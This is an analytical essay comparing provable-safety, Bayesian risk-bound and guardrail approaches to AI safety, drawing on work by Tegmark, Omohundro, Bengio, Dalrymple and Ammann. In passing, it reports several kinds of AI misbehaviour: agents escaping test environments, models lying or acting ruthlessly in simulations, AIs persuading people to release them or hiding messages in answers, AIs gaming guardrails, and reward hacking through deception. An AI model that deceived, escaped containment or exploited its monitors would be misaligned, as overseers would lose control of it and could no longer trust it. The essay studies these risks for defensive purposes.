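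This matters less for some targets than others. Tegmark's group is working with the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the messaging app Signal. The essential requirement, that only the intended recipient can read a message, is short enough for many experts to examine, and all users want it. No expert knows how to write "do no harm" in Lean, even though it is shorter. Tegmark and Omohundro's case for putting proof first is most persuasive for infrastructure like Signal.

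### Tools first, and superintelligence later

Both men want AI to remain a tool. In Omohundro's version, a powerful AI has no goals of its own. It accepts only formal problem specifications and returns solutions with proofs. He claims it could solve any problem people want solved as well as an autonomous agent could. Tegmark said in 2025 that controllable tools could help cure cancer and take people to the stars if developers took the time to learn how to build them.

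Hatfield-Dodds called tool AI unstable and uncompetitive. Omohundro shares the worry about instability because people can easily turn a powerful tool into an agent. He wants provably secure hardware that would limit how much computing power an AI can use and whether it can copy itself. He says less about competition. A commenter on Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work people could hand to an AI under such strict conditions. Much of that work, such as teaching a class or negotiating a lease, has no formal specification. A company that insisted on a specification would lose business to a rival that didn't, unless the law required both to have one.

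Tegmark wants the law to do so, and the safety bounds he proposed in 2023 were one way. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, where he is president, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

The ban takes priority over every technical method, including proof, because it would apply while all of them are still unfinished. Its condition, a scientific consensus, also differs from the one in Tegmark's 2023 talk, because scientists could base that consensus on proofs but also on tests and a better understanding of how networks work. This difference is not evidence that Tegmark has lowered his standard, since a statement meant to attract many signatures may be vaguer than its organiser's own view.

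A ban would also depend on methods that Tegmark and Omohundro rank below proof. Inspectors would have to monitor data centres and evaluate the models trained there, at least until verified hardware could enforce the limits by itself. If Omohundro is right that a phone may soon run a dangerous model, inspectors could monitor only the largest projects.

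## How Bengio combines estimated risk bounds with other safeguards

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan requires people to write specifications that an adversary cannot exploit. Yoshua Bengio doubts that anyone can do this for ethical behaviour in general. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that it appears impossible to formally state the difference between right and wrong without listing every case. They compare the task to drafting a law without loopholes.

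Bengio proposes that people describe harm in ordinary language, perhaps using a document like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An AI would then consider many interpretations of that description and many theories of how the world works, and estimate how dangerous an action would be if one of the more worrying theories were true.

### Many theories and a cautious bound

In his 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio is most concerned about an AI that is confidently wrong about harm. Ordinary training produces one neural network that fits the data, although many other explanations may fit just as well. If the network has learned a wrong one, it can give a false answer without any sign of doubt.

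Bengio uses "guarantee" to mean a bound on risk that becomes correct as computing power grows, which the 2024 joint paper's loose definition allows. He wants the AI to keep every theory that the data have not ruled out and to weight each by the evidence for it. The AI should not take an action if any plausible theory predicts that it would cause major harm.

Suppose the town's AI proposes running its battery hard on a hot afternoon, and nobody has inspected the coolant pump since winter. The engineers consider three theories: the pump is healthy, worn or blocked. They give these theories starting weights, or *prior probabilities*, of 84%, 12% and 4%. A short test run should end warm 25% of the time if the pump is healthy, 50% if it is worn and 75% if it is blocked.

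The test run ends warm. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the theory gave to this result:

$$0.84 \times 0.25 = 0.21 \qquad 0.12 \times 0.50 = 0.06 \qquad 0.04 \times 0.75 = 0.03$$

The products add up to 0.30. Dividing each by 0.30 gives the new weights, or *posterior probabilities*: 70%, 20% and 10%.

The theories also predict different risks. The chance of a fire that afternoon is 1 in 100,000 with a healthy pump, 10 in 100,000 with a worn one and 300 in 100,000 with a blocked one. The town will accept at most 50 in 100,000. The weighted average is about 33 in 100,000, so an AI that relied on it would go ahead, even though a blocked pump would make the risk six times the limit.

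In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows who. If all the members were equally credible, the safe policy would be to listen to whoever predicts the most harm. They usually are not, so the paper offers two rules for balancing caution against plausibility.

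The *single-theory rule* multiplies each theory's weight by the harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product as the bound. After the warm run, the blocked-pump theory has the largest product, so the bound is 300 and the AI must not run the battery hard.

The *shortlist rule* ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk that any theory on the shortlist predicts. The table uses an $\alpha$ of 0.001 and shows what happens if the engineers do more test runs and all of them end cool.

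| Evidence so far | Weights: healthy, worn, blocked | Average risk per 100,000 | Single-theory bound | Shortlist bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warm run | 70%, 20%, 10% | 33 | 300 | 300 |
| One warm run, four cool | 94.5%, 5.3%, 0.17% | 2 | 1 | 300 |
| One warm run, five cool | 96.3%, 3.6%, 0.06% | 1.5 | 1 | 10 |

The single-theory rule allows the plan after four cool runs, and the shortlist rule allows it after five. If the pump is actually worn, the shortlist bound by then equals the true risk of 10, while the single-theory bound is only 1.

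### What the theorems assume

The theorem for the single-theory rule assumes that the theories are distinct and can be numbered, even if there are infinitely many. It also assumes that the true theory is among them, with a prior above zero, and that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. Under these conditions, with probability 1, the bound eventually stops falling below the true risk. The theorem does not give the number of observations this takes, but six are evidently too few in the example of the town with the worn pump.

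The shortlist rule has a stronger theorem. The observations can depend on one another and on what the AI has done, and the bound does not need time to become reliable. If $\delta$ is the chance of failure that people will tolerate and $P_{\text{true}}$ is the prior of the true theory, the requirement is

$$\alpha < \delta \times P_{\text{true}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory then always stays on the shortlist, so the bound is never too low. The lowest prior in the battery example is 4%, so for a $\delta$ of 5%, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, and 0.001 satisfies this. The town can therefore be 95% sure of its bounds, whichever of the three theories is right.

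But if the real danger is a wiring fault that nobody put on the list, neither theorem applies. A longer list makes such an omission less likely but also lowers the prior of each theory. The engineers then need a smaller $\alpha$, which lengthens the shortlist and makes it more likely that some theory on it predicts disaster from almost anything the AI might do.

Bengio and his co-authors ran into this problem in the experiment in their 2024 paper. An agent played a game on a machine with ten levers, each paying a random reward. The average rewards depended on a hidden pattern of ten yes-or-no facts, so there were 1,024 theories of the pattern, all equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeded a certain limit, the machine exploded and the game ended. The most profitable levers were therefore the most dangerous, which the researchers meant to imitate conflicts between profit and safety.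 They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls each.

When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the shortlist rule forbade nearly everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. The theorem needs an $\alpha$ this small here, because 95% confidence requires a value below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000. With middling values, the rule did slightly better or slightly worse than simply averaging the theories. With large values, it usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The theorem is sound, but it seems to guarantee little at the settings that let the agent earn much reward.

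The game also showed that limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Even a guardrail given the true pattern allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per pull. An agent that took a 10% risk 25 times would have a 7% chance of surviving.

One result in the paper helps with the sensor problem that weakens proofs about physical systems. The theories "a fire has broken out" and "the smoke detector has recorded a fire" make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the detector, so ordinary data can't distinguish them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the shortlist very probably contains both as long as the detector works. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the AI can refuse to tamper at all, even before it has evidence to distinguish the two theories.

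### When a neural network does the estimating

Bengio proposes training a neural network to estimate the weights of theories of the world, because nobody can write down every theory and calculate its exact weight. Most of the calculation happens during training, so answers come quickly afterwards. But the theorems are about exact weights, and the 2024 paper lists the network's errors among its six open problems. One question is how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to exploit loopholes in the estimator.

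Bengio's essay distinguishes three kinds of error. One is that the network gives weight to a theory that the data contradict, such as that batteries catch fire at full moon. This would only make the AI too cautious, and training can correct it by checking the network's theories against the data. Another is that the network gets the weights slightly wrong, which engineers can measure and allow for with a safety margin.

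The serious error occurs when the network lacks a relevant theory. For example, if it has never learned that pumps can be blocked, it will estimate the risk at 10 in 100,000 when the real figure is 300 in 100,000, and having it generate more theories is unlikely to reveal the omission.

Bengio suggests using a second, more exploratory generator to look for missing theories, and giving the network more time to search before a risky decision. He also wants its theories to be readable and its training to include the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that people had missed too. An AI that caught every danger that scientists had described would greatly improve on human institutions, but it would not address Omohundro's fear of a superhuman system that finds an attack nobody has imagined.

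Bengio writes that it would be "even better" for a neural network to construct a mathematical proof that no plausible theory predicts harm above the threshold, an approach he credits to Dalrymple. He thus prefers proof to his own estimates because it gives more confidence, but he does not treat it as a requirement for safety. The 2024 paper is stricter about testing, stating that neither evaluations nor governance measures provide "any form of safety guarantee" when they detect no bad behaviour. This is claim (a), that only proof yields a guarantee, except that Bengio and his co-authors also count bounds that hold only in the limit as guarantees.

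### Training a predictor that wants nothing

A cautious estimate is of little use if the AI producing it has reasons to lie, so since 2025 Bengio has aimed to build a predictor without goals. He told 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". *The Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system is able to do). LawZero wants to limit goal-directedness and affordances while leaving intelligence free to grow.

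Bengio traces the danger to how companies train their models. The models first learn to imitate people, who have goals and sometimes deceive one another, and then receive rewards for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing both steps.

Their first change is to label the training data. If the pump's manufacturer writes that the pump is in perfect condition, the data record only that the manufacturer wrote this. The predictor must separately assign a probability to the claim being true. Direct measurements and mathematical proofs are labelled as facts. The predictor thus learns to explain what people write, whereas a chatbot learns to imitate it. The paper sets out what this labelling must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

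The other change is that training must never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers. Suppose an AI forecasts that a bank will fail, customers hear the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If its developers scored its forecasts against outcomes like this, it could learn to make them come true. Bengio and his co-authors therefore train the predictor only on a fixed set of past data. It can still predict what would happen if someone published its forecast, but training doesn't reward it for causing any particular result.

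Training involves chance, so it could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this:

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Bengio and his co-authors define $R$ by sorting all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same score on the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of randomly initialised predictors in any band that would be dangerous, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share in any band. If $R$ is 1 in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in a million.

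The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and all the difficulty is in showing that $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and his co-authors argue that $C$ should be small because nothing in training pushes towards danger, and that $R$ should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and severe harm to 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20,000}$.

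They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and it is a poor guide to $R$. A single flaw, such as underestimating harm whenever the chatbot sounds affectionate, could cause all 10,000 errors at once, much as one ice storm stopped all three of Eastville's generators. The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but without that assumption the argument that $R$ is small becomes much less precise. Engineers can't check whether $R$ is small by generating random networks and counting the dangerous ones, because a random network almost never predicts as well as a trained one. The paper concedes that neither number is directly computable in practice.

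Red-teamers can test whether $R$ is small by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar scores. Finding many would show that it is not small, but finding none would not prove that it is. Bengio and his co-authors also suggest checking whether a predictor gives a claim the same probability when the claim is rephrased or translated, since a difference would show that the predictor had not captured its meaning. They leave validating their assumptions empirically to future work.

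LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents built around the predictor. LawZero is now working on such agents. Without tests of the assumptions, the theorem gives a reason to try this training method but does not quantify how safe the resulting predictor would be.

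### A guardrail for agents that other people build

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists, helping researchers build more intelligent AI safely, and acting as a guardrail on agents. They call the guardrail a pragmatic way to manage risk if society builds powerful agents despite the danger.

A guardrail is designed to be added to another system. It estimates the probability that an action proposed by that system would cause harm, then allows or blocks the action. A company could add one to an existing agent without retraining the agent, but would still have good reason to train the agent well. Suppose the guardrail misses 1 harmful proposal in 100. If a well-trained agent makes a harmful proposal once in 10,000 tries, harm gets through once in a million tries. If a badly trained agent makes one once in 100 tries, harm gets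 through once in 10,000. This assumes that the guardrail is equally good at catching both agents' harmful proposals, which would be false if one agent had learned to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* shows how the predictor can also screen its own answers. In its example, a user asks how likely a certain procedure is to produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates 55%, but before releasing this figure, the system uses the predictor to estimate the probability of harm with and without the release. Releasing it would carry a 30% chance of harm, so the system returns "noprediction".

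The comparison matters because some harm may happen even without the answer. If the chance of harm without it were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds by about 42. If the chance were already 29%, the answer would make almost no difference, and the system might release it.

The rule works only if saying nothing is safe, so an agent running a power grid would also need a fallback, as in Dalrymple's design. The risks from answers that look harmless can also accumulate. If each of 100 answers raises the odds of some disaster by 5% and the effects multiply, the odds end up about 130 times as high. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 paper and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, though they leave the details to later work.

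Bengio wants other protections in addition to the guardrail. The 2025 paper mentions restricting an agent's knowledge to one field, limiting the actions it can take, and keeping it from planning far ahead. None of these requires a proof or an estimate of risk. In a talk that year, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) presented the guardrail together with a call for regulation.

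Bengio also thinks that a perfect technical method would not be enough. According to Fortune (2026), he fears that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and he chose LawZero's board partly to guard against this. After several AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, he supported more immediate measures. *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) reports that he, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues want models capable of hacking cut off from the internet by default. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) describes an open letter whose signatories also want AI breaches made public. Companies could meet these demands long before anyone has a working Scientist AI.

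### What he signs and what he works on

The Singapore Consensus, which Bengio helped to plan, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chaired, are even broader in scope. At the report's launch, he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*The ball is in policymakers' hands*). According to Transformer, the report found that efforts to reduce the risks were not keeping up with AI's growing capabilities.

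These documents are weak evidence of how Bengio himself ranks the methods. Researchers could have signed the Singapore Consensus whether they expected Scientist AI to provide most of the safety or thought it deserved only a small share of the funding. As chair of a report written for governments, Bengio could hardly have used it to promote his own design.

Bengio's work at LawZero is a better guide to his preferences, because he chooses what to work on there. His research focuses on a predictor that should be honest because of how it is trained, and he says he is increasingly confident in it. In October 2026 he wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work.

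He gave that figure in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to AI researchers that urges safety-minded staff to quit the leading laboratories. Most of his reasons concern incentives. He writes that the companies' safety work sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship, and that their chief executives are under pressure from shareholders, the pursuit of profit and the race they believe they are in. He had made a similar point to Fortune in January, saying that many AI company leaders shared his concerns but believed they had to stay at the frontier to do any good.

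Bengio also writes in the letter that the field still does not know how to control the systems it is building, and that no company is prepared to build AI safely. On its website, LawZero calls the current approach "dangerously flawed" and blames the way the leading companies train their models. Bengio asks staff to leave their employers, rather than introduce better methods there, because he doubts that the companies would slow down enough for better methods to matter.

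Bengio does not dismiss testing, monitoring or interpretability in the letter, and his complaint that companies have given safety research too low a priority implies that he wants more of it. He also uses the letter to recruit, writing that LawZero and similar groups lack time and "people like you", which is a reason to read his verdict on LawZero's competitors with some care.

His advice is also in tension with his technical plan. A guardrail for other companies' agents is useful only if those companies install it, set a strict threshold and accept the delays when it blocks something. The staff most likely to insist on these steps are the ones he is asking to leave. He concedes that people inside the laboratories have far more information and resources than outsiders. If enough of them leave, LawZero may need a law to get its guardrail installed, and he does not expect sufficient regulation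 in time.

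## How deadlines and failed coordination changed Dalrymple's ranking

Dalrymple shares Bengio's doubt that sufficient regulation will come in time, and it has changed his plans more than it has changed Bengio's. He originally wanted the leading AI laboratories and their governments to agree on a single, proof-based way of using powerful AI. He no longer expects that agreement. He still thinks the method would work, but he now relies mainly on AI systems that are good because of how companies train them, with proofs as one of their tools.

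### A compromise from the start

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which Dalrymple wrote as davidad in December 2022, described a much larger project than a gatekeeper for a power grid. People and AI systems would together write a world model covering the science that matters for human survival. Representatives of many groups would state what they wanted to protect, and another AI would search for a strategy that served those aims. A program would then try to prove that the strategy kept the risk of disaster low in every version of the world the model allowed. The AI that carried out the strategy was meant to end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI. Dalrymple called the design an "open agency" because many people and narrow AI systems would share the work, as in a public agency, with no single AI agent in charge.

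The plan depended on several hypotheses. One was that a world model could cover enough science and still be understandable to people. Another was that a list of formal conditions could make human survival very likely without defining everything people value. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, gives his analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. If a hypothesis was false, Dalrymple expected the plan to end in "a flop rather than a catastrophe", because people would discover the problem before deploying the AI.

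Interpretability and red-teaming came late in this plan, as extra checks on a strategy that already had a proof. Kolly and Segerie write that interpretability might not be essential if the proof worked, though Dalrymple expected at least one of the parties to ask for it.

Yet proof was not his first choice. When a commenter suggested building trust in AIs in other ways, davidad replied that he would prefer to trust them as "virtuous moral agents", but feared that research towards this would not succeed before somebody built AGI. In another reply he called his plan a compromise "motivated by short timelines". So even in 2022 he did not hold (b), that any safe system must include proof. He chose proof because of a forecast about which research would finish first, and that forecast could change.

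In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple recalls expecting the work to take 5 to 10 years, which meant finishing between 2027 and 2032. Many people thought this was absurdly fast. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, told him it would take 30 to 60 years.

The plan also had political deadlines. According to Kolly and Segerie, the laboratories had to commit themselves by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium should exist by 2029. They thought the main laboratories would have to stop building ever larger models for at least a year. One reviewer of the plan doubted that this was politically feasible even if all the technology worked, and Dalrymple now holds a similar view.

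### Agreement by demonstration

Dalrymple published the first Safeguarded AI thesis in February 2024, partly to bring about that agreement. As Ammann later summarised it, the programme would show that frontier AI could earn money in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, which would help build a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. If an AI behind a gatekeeper had cut the cost of balancing Britain's grid, for example, gatekeepers would have been harder to dismiss as an expensive luxury. A later version of the thesis added ideas for international cooperation, which ARIA thought might include joint working groups and shared funding.

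The programme's documents differ on how far other methods can be relied on. In ARIA's launch announcement, Dalrymple says that current techniques "can't be relied upon in isolation" to make highly advanced AI safe. This leaves open whether a company could make such AI safe by combining red-teaming, monitoring and oversight. In his thesis, he rules that out with the words "even in combination". On a page inviting researchers to apply, ARIA wrote that nobody can rely on these techniques "empirically".

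The thesis is the best guide to his view, because he wrote it for experts and argued for it at length. It comes close to (b) for very capable AI. But none of the three wordings implies (d), that other methods deserve little or no effort, because a technique that is unreliable on its own can still be useful alongside proof.

### Where the £18 million went

The programme originally had three parts, which funded mathematical tools, machine learning to produce AI systems that could use those tools, and applications. In November 2025, shortly before the deadline to apply, Dalrymple cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning part.

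In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop the skills that Safeguarded AI needed, but now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of them soon anyway. He told two colleagues that he would probably not select a team. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't just stop. According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for this work, almost a third of the programme's £59 million, went to the mathematical tools instead.

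Dalrymple cancelled the funding for AI that could do formal work because such AI was arriving without his help, not because he had lost confidence in proof. But the same progress left less time for everything else. If a model can write difficult proofs several years earlier than expected, other models can probably attack a power station earlier too, and governments have fewer years to agree on gatekeepers.

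ARIA then changed the applications as well, dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and supply chains and moving the focus to cybersecurity. ARIA explains on its programme page that the original plan rested partly on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which rapid progress had disproved. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it, so the spread of openly available models gave ARIA the same reason as Omohundro to protect the systems that attackers target.

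Dalrymple gave ARIA two reasons for starting with software. Engineers learn quickly whether a software change works, so the programme could have an effect sooner. And as AI systems take on long research tasks by themselves, people need better tools to oversee that work.

His leading candidate for a first product was a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet. Suppose the town's control room used to send commands to its generators over a private cable and now sends them over the internet. Anyone who can forge a command can switch off a generator. Engineers might prove that the generator's computer acts only on commands signed with the control room's key, whatever else an attacker sends. They would have to model the software and the attacker's possible messages, but they could ignore the weather and the demand for power.

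There was also a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, which had built formally verified software for real vehicles about a decade earlier. Ammann reports that its verified components withstood sustained red-teaming, including on a manned helicopter. This result is one of the best arguments for proof. The proof covered the properties that the engineers had written down, and the red-teaming gave some evidence that these were the properties that mattered.

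Such proofs used to take far more labour as systems grew, and ARIA is betting that AI will change this. It has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

### Feasible, but too late

In the 2026 interview, host Nathan Labenz asked whether the original approach was still technically feasible, and Dalrymple said it was. He thinks engineers could build a container that even a superintelligence could not escape for another 20 or 30 years. The hard part is getting useful work out of the superintelligence, because an AI that can talk to people may persuade them to release it.

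His solution is to ask only questions with a single correct answer. As Ammann argued about generator plans, an AI cannot hide a message in an answer it has no freedom to vary. Dalrymple's example is the design of a face mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. Thousands of designs might meet those requirements, so people would add a ranked list of perhaps 50 tie-breakers, such as the smoothest shape or the most even curvature. Nobody would care much about the curvature itself, but the tie-breakers would remove the AI's choices. The AI would then have to prove that its design was the single best one.

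Dalrymple estimates that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify this tightly. At 2023 world output, that is $5 trillion to $13 trillion a year. He did not explain how he got this range, so it is best read as an informed guess. Even at the upper figure, 88% of GDP comes from other tasks. A country that accepted the restriction would give up a superintelligence's help with most of its work and would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

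Timing is one of Dalrymple's two reasons for giving up on provable safety as the main plan. He says the method would have to be ready now to keep anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence. The research is roughly on schedule, but AI has advanced faster. He expects a long document on the theory of world modelling in September 2026 and useful tools by the end of 2027, which is the early end of his original estimate.

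His other reason is political. Dalrymple had made strong speeches in favour of international governance at the Bletchley summit, but by January 2026 he saw little hope in it, as he explained in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a written dialogue with Vals. Governments had lost interest in AI safety and in cooperation. More fundamentally, he thought that openly available models and China's progress in making chips had made the spread of powerful AI unavoidable. In the later interview he stressed a reported Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. He argues that China's leaders have good reason to believe in the project, whether or not it succeeds, and that this belief is enough to make an agreement to slow down unattractive.

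He also argues that success in training AI well has made a slowdown harder to agree on. In an example with invented numbers, a government believes that racing ahead carries a 50% chance of its own AI escaping control, while agreeing to a pause carries a 20% chance of a rival cheating and defeating it. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it prefers the pause. If AI training then improves and the government lowers the 50% to 5%, racing looks safer than pausing, although a 5% chance of disaster is still appalling.

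This calculation depends only on the risk the government believes it faces. The government would race if it believed the risk was 5%, even if the true risk were still 50%. Dalrymple accepts that a serious incident that nobody could blame on misuse might change governments' minds, though he thinks it unlikely.

Dalrymple still thinks some agreements are possible. He thinks the United States and China could agree to stop releasing their most capable models for anyone to download, because both could do so and continue to race.

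### Proofs between friendly AIs

Dalrymple now expects many well-aligned AIs and some rogue ones. In his new plan, the good AIs form a coalition to keep the rogue ones from causing a catastrophe. He thinks the good AIs will cooperate more easily because they have similar goals, while each rogue AI has its own. To cooperate, they need to "prove things to each other", and he expects AIs to be the main users of the tools that Safeguarded AI is building.

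Suppose Westville's AI writes a program that lets Westville and Eastville share electricity in an emergency. Eastville's AI can't inspect the other AI's intentions, but it can check a proof that the program never takes more than 10 megawatts from Eastville. The check protects Eastville whether Westville's AI is rogue or friendly but mistaken. In the dialogue, Vals and Dalrymple discuss trusting AIs to have good intentions without trusting them to avoid errors, and Dalrymple describes formal verification as a way to remove the remaining confabulations and deceptions.

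A coalition might also cope with members that occasionally misbehave. Labenz suggested that future AIs might do months of work from a single instruction, with a chance of perhaps 1 in 1,000 of betraying their user along the way. Dalrymple agreed that this was plausible and replied that 20 AIs working together would still be in good shape. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day and a decision takes 11 votes, the chance that a majority defects is about

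$$\binom{20}{11} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{11} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-28}$$

This assumes that the AIs defect independently, an assumption that failed for Eastville's generators in the ice storm. If all 20 share a flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being triggered on any day, the majority is no safer than a single AI. The chance that the flaw is triggered at least once in a year is about 31%.

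Dalrymple's remedy is to make the AIs more diverse. He thinks different system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a model behaves, would probably be enough, and separately trained models would be better. But he also describes a flaw that prompts might not remove, which is that Anthropic's Claude behaves ruthlessly in business simulations run by Andon Labs. He suspects this is because Anthropic told Claude during training that it was in a test and that breaking the test was helpful, which taught it that simulations don't count. If he is right, 20 copies of Claude would probably share the habit.

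Eastville's proof covers the program for sharing electricity but does not show whether Westville's AI is good. The coalition needs most of its members to be good, or at least the good ones to be stronger. Dalrymple relies on evidence from observing AI systems to establish this.

### Evidence he cannot pass on

As a child, Dalrymple read the futurist Ray Kurzweil and came to believe that very intelligent machines would also be wise. He changed his mind because of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go without seeing any human games and beat a predecessor that had learned from people. Its success suggested to him that an AI could become extremely capable at something destructive without picking up any human values.

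Language models gradually changed his mind back. He has questioned each new generation since GPT-2 to find out whether they were becoming wise, and in 2025 he began to think they were, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. He does not think progress has been steady. He calls OpenAI's o3 a pathological liar and considers Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps in the wrong direction, followed by a recovery in Claude Fable 5.

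He also cites research on *emergent misalignment*, which found that a model trained on examples of insecure computer code praised Hitler when asked about politics. Dalrymple infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, so training that improves one kind of behaviour tends to improve the rest. He therefore expects that a badly misaligned model should misbehave noticeably in many situations, as he thinks o3 did, and that customers will avoid it. The finding is evidence that a model's good and bad behaviours are connected. But it also shows that a small amount of bad training may corrupt a model broadly, and customers would have no reason to avoid a model that hid its aims well.

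According to the introduction to the interview, he put the risk of catastrophe above 70% in 2022. He gave a figure of 5 to 8% in the January dialogue, which he still called unacceptable, and less than 5% in the interview. He divides this remainder into five dangers of about 1% each:

- He is wrong that AIs tend to become wise.
- Solar farms for AI take the land that people need to grow food.
- Someone uses AI to create an exceptionally deadly pandemic.
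- A country launches an attack with a military AI whose power it has misjudged.
- Two strong but violent coalitions of AIs go to war.

Proof tools would help against some of these. For example, Dalrymple suggests verifying that an automated factory makes only protective masks. This could help in a pandemic without anyone having to prove which viruses are dangerous. Proof tools would do little about the competition for land.

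Dalrymple puts the chance that he is wrong about wisdom at 1%, which leaves very little room for error given how he reached his view. He calls his evidence "radically empirical" and admits that he "can't even transfer the evidence" to anyone else. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he gives published findings less weight than his own impressions. He advises listeners to talk to a model with patient curiosity for a dozen turns, work with it on its own system prompt, and see for themselves.

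Many people could follow that advice and still learn little. A model trained on human writing and rewarded for pleasing people might sound wise whether or not it was. Labenz had Claude Fable 5 write the introduction to the episode, and it wrote that its own agreement with Dalrymple fits his theory, but fits equally well the theory that the model reflects what wise-sounding people approve of. A dozen friendly turns of conversation are also a much weaker test than the professional evaluations Dalrymple criticised in his 2024 thesis.

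In his defence, Dalrymple is using this evidence to decide what to work on, which takes less certainty than approving an AI for use in a power grid. A researcher may reasonably act on a hunch, but a government could not base a licence on it, and a rival laboratory could not rely on it, because neither could check it.

In another dialogue that month, Gabriel Alfour sharply disagreed about whether there is a "natural abstraction" of good, a concept of goodness that very different minds would discover for themselves. Dalrymple needs something like this to be true, since he expects self-improving AIs to converge on it. Vals raised more practical doubts. Many users report that even Claude Opus 4.5, one of Dalrymple's favourite examples, regularly lies to them or misleads them. A model could also seem settled in its values and still depart from them in an unfamiliar situation. Vals asked whether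 it was worth trusting such impressions instead of pausing, since a pause would lower the risk under a much wider range of views.

Dalrymple thinks it is too late for a pause. He says in the dialogue that pausing in 2023 would have been better, but that open models are now so close to dangerous abilities in hacking and biology that stopping would leave people without the AIs they need for defence. His example of such defence is rewriting all critical software as verified code. This argument is stronger than his evidence about wisdom, because it would still partly hold if AIs were only moderately trustworthy and people checked their code with proofs.

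His advice to AI companies is mostly about training. He wants them to stop rewarding models for passing automatic tests, since a model can learn to pass by deception, and to have a model judge its own answers by written principles. This seems to conflict with what he told ARIA in November 2025, when he recommended the programme's proof tools to AI companies as a source of training tasks. He argued that a proof-checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a model is rewarded only for valid proofs of good specifications. If a specification is weak, the model could still learn to exploit its gaps.

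### Ammann's narrower ground

Ammann also gave up on early agreement about gatekeepers, but she did not put her confidence in AI's character instead. She had always claimed less for the method. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* states that it is not a general cure for AI risk and sets out where it applies.

Dalrymple's range starts with AIs that are too dangerous for people to deal with directly, including any that could improve themselves without help. Dalrymple thinks evaluations and today's training methods probably won't be enough from that point on, which implies that they may be adequate for weaker systems. The range ends where an AI could exploit new physics, because a world model based on known science would no longer cover everything the AI could do. Within this range, GS AI is a way to contain an AI rather than give it better goals.

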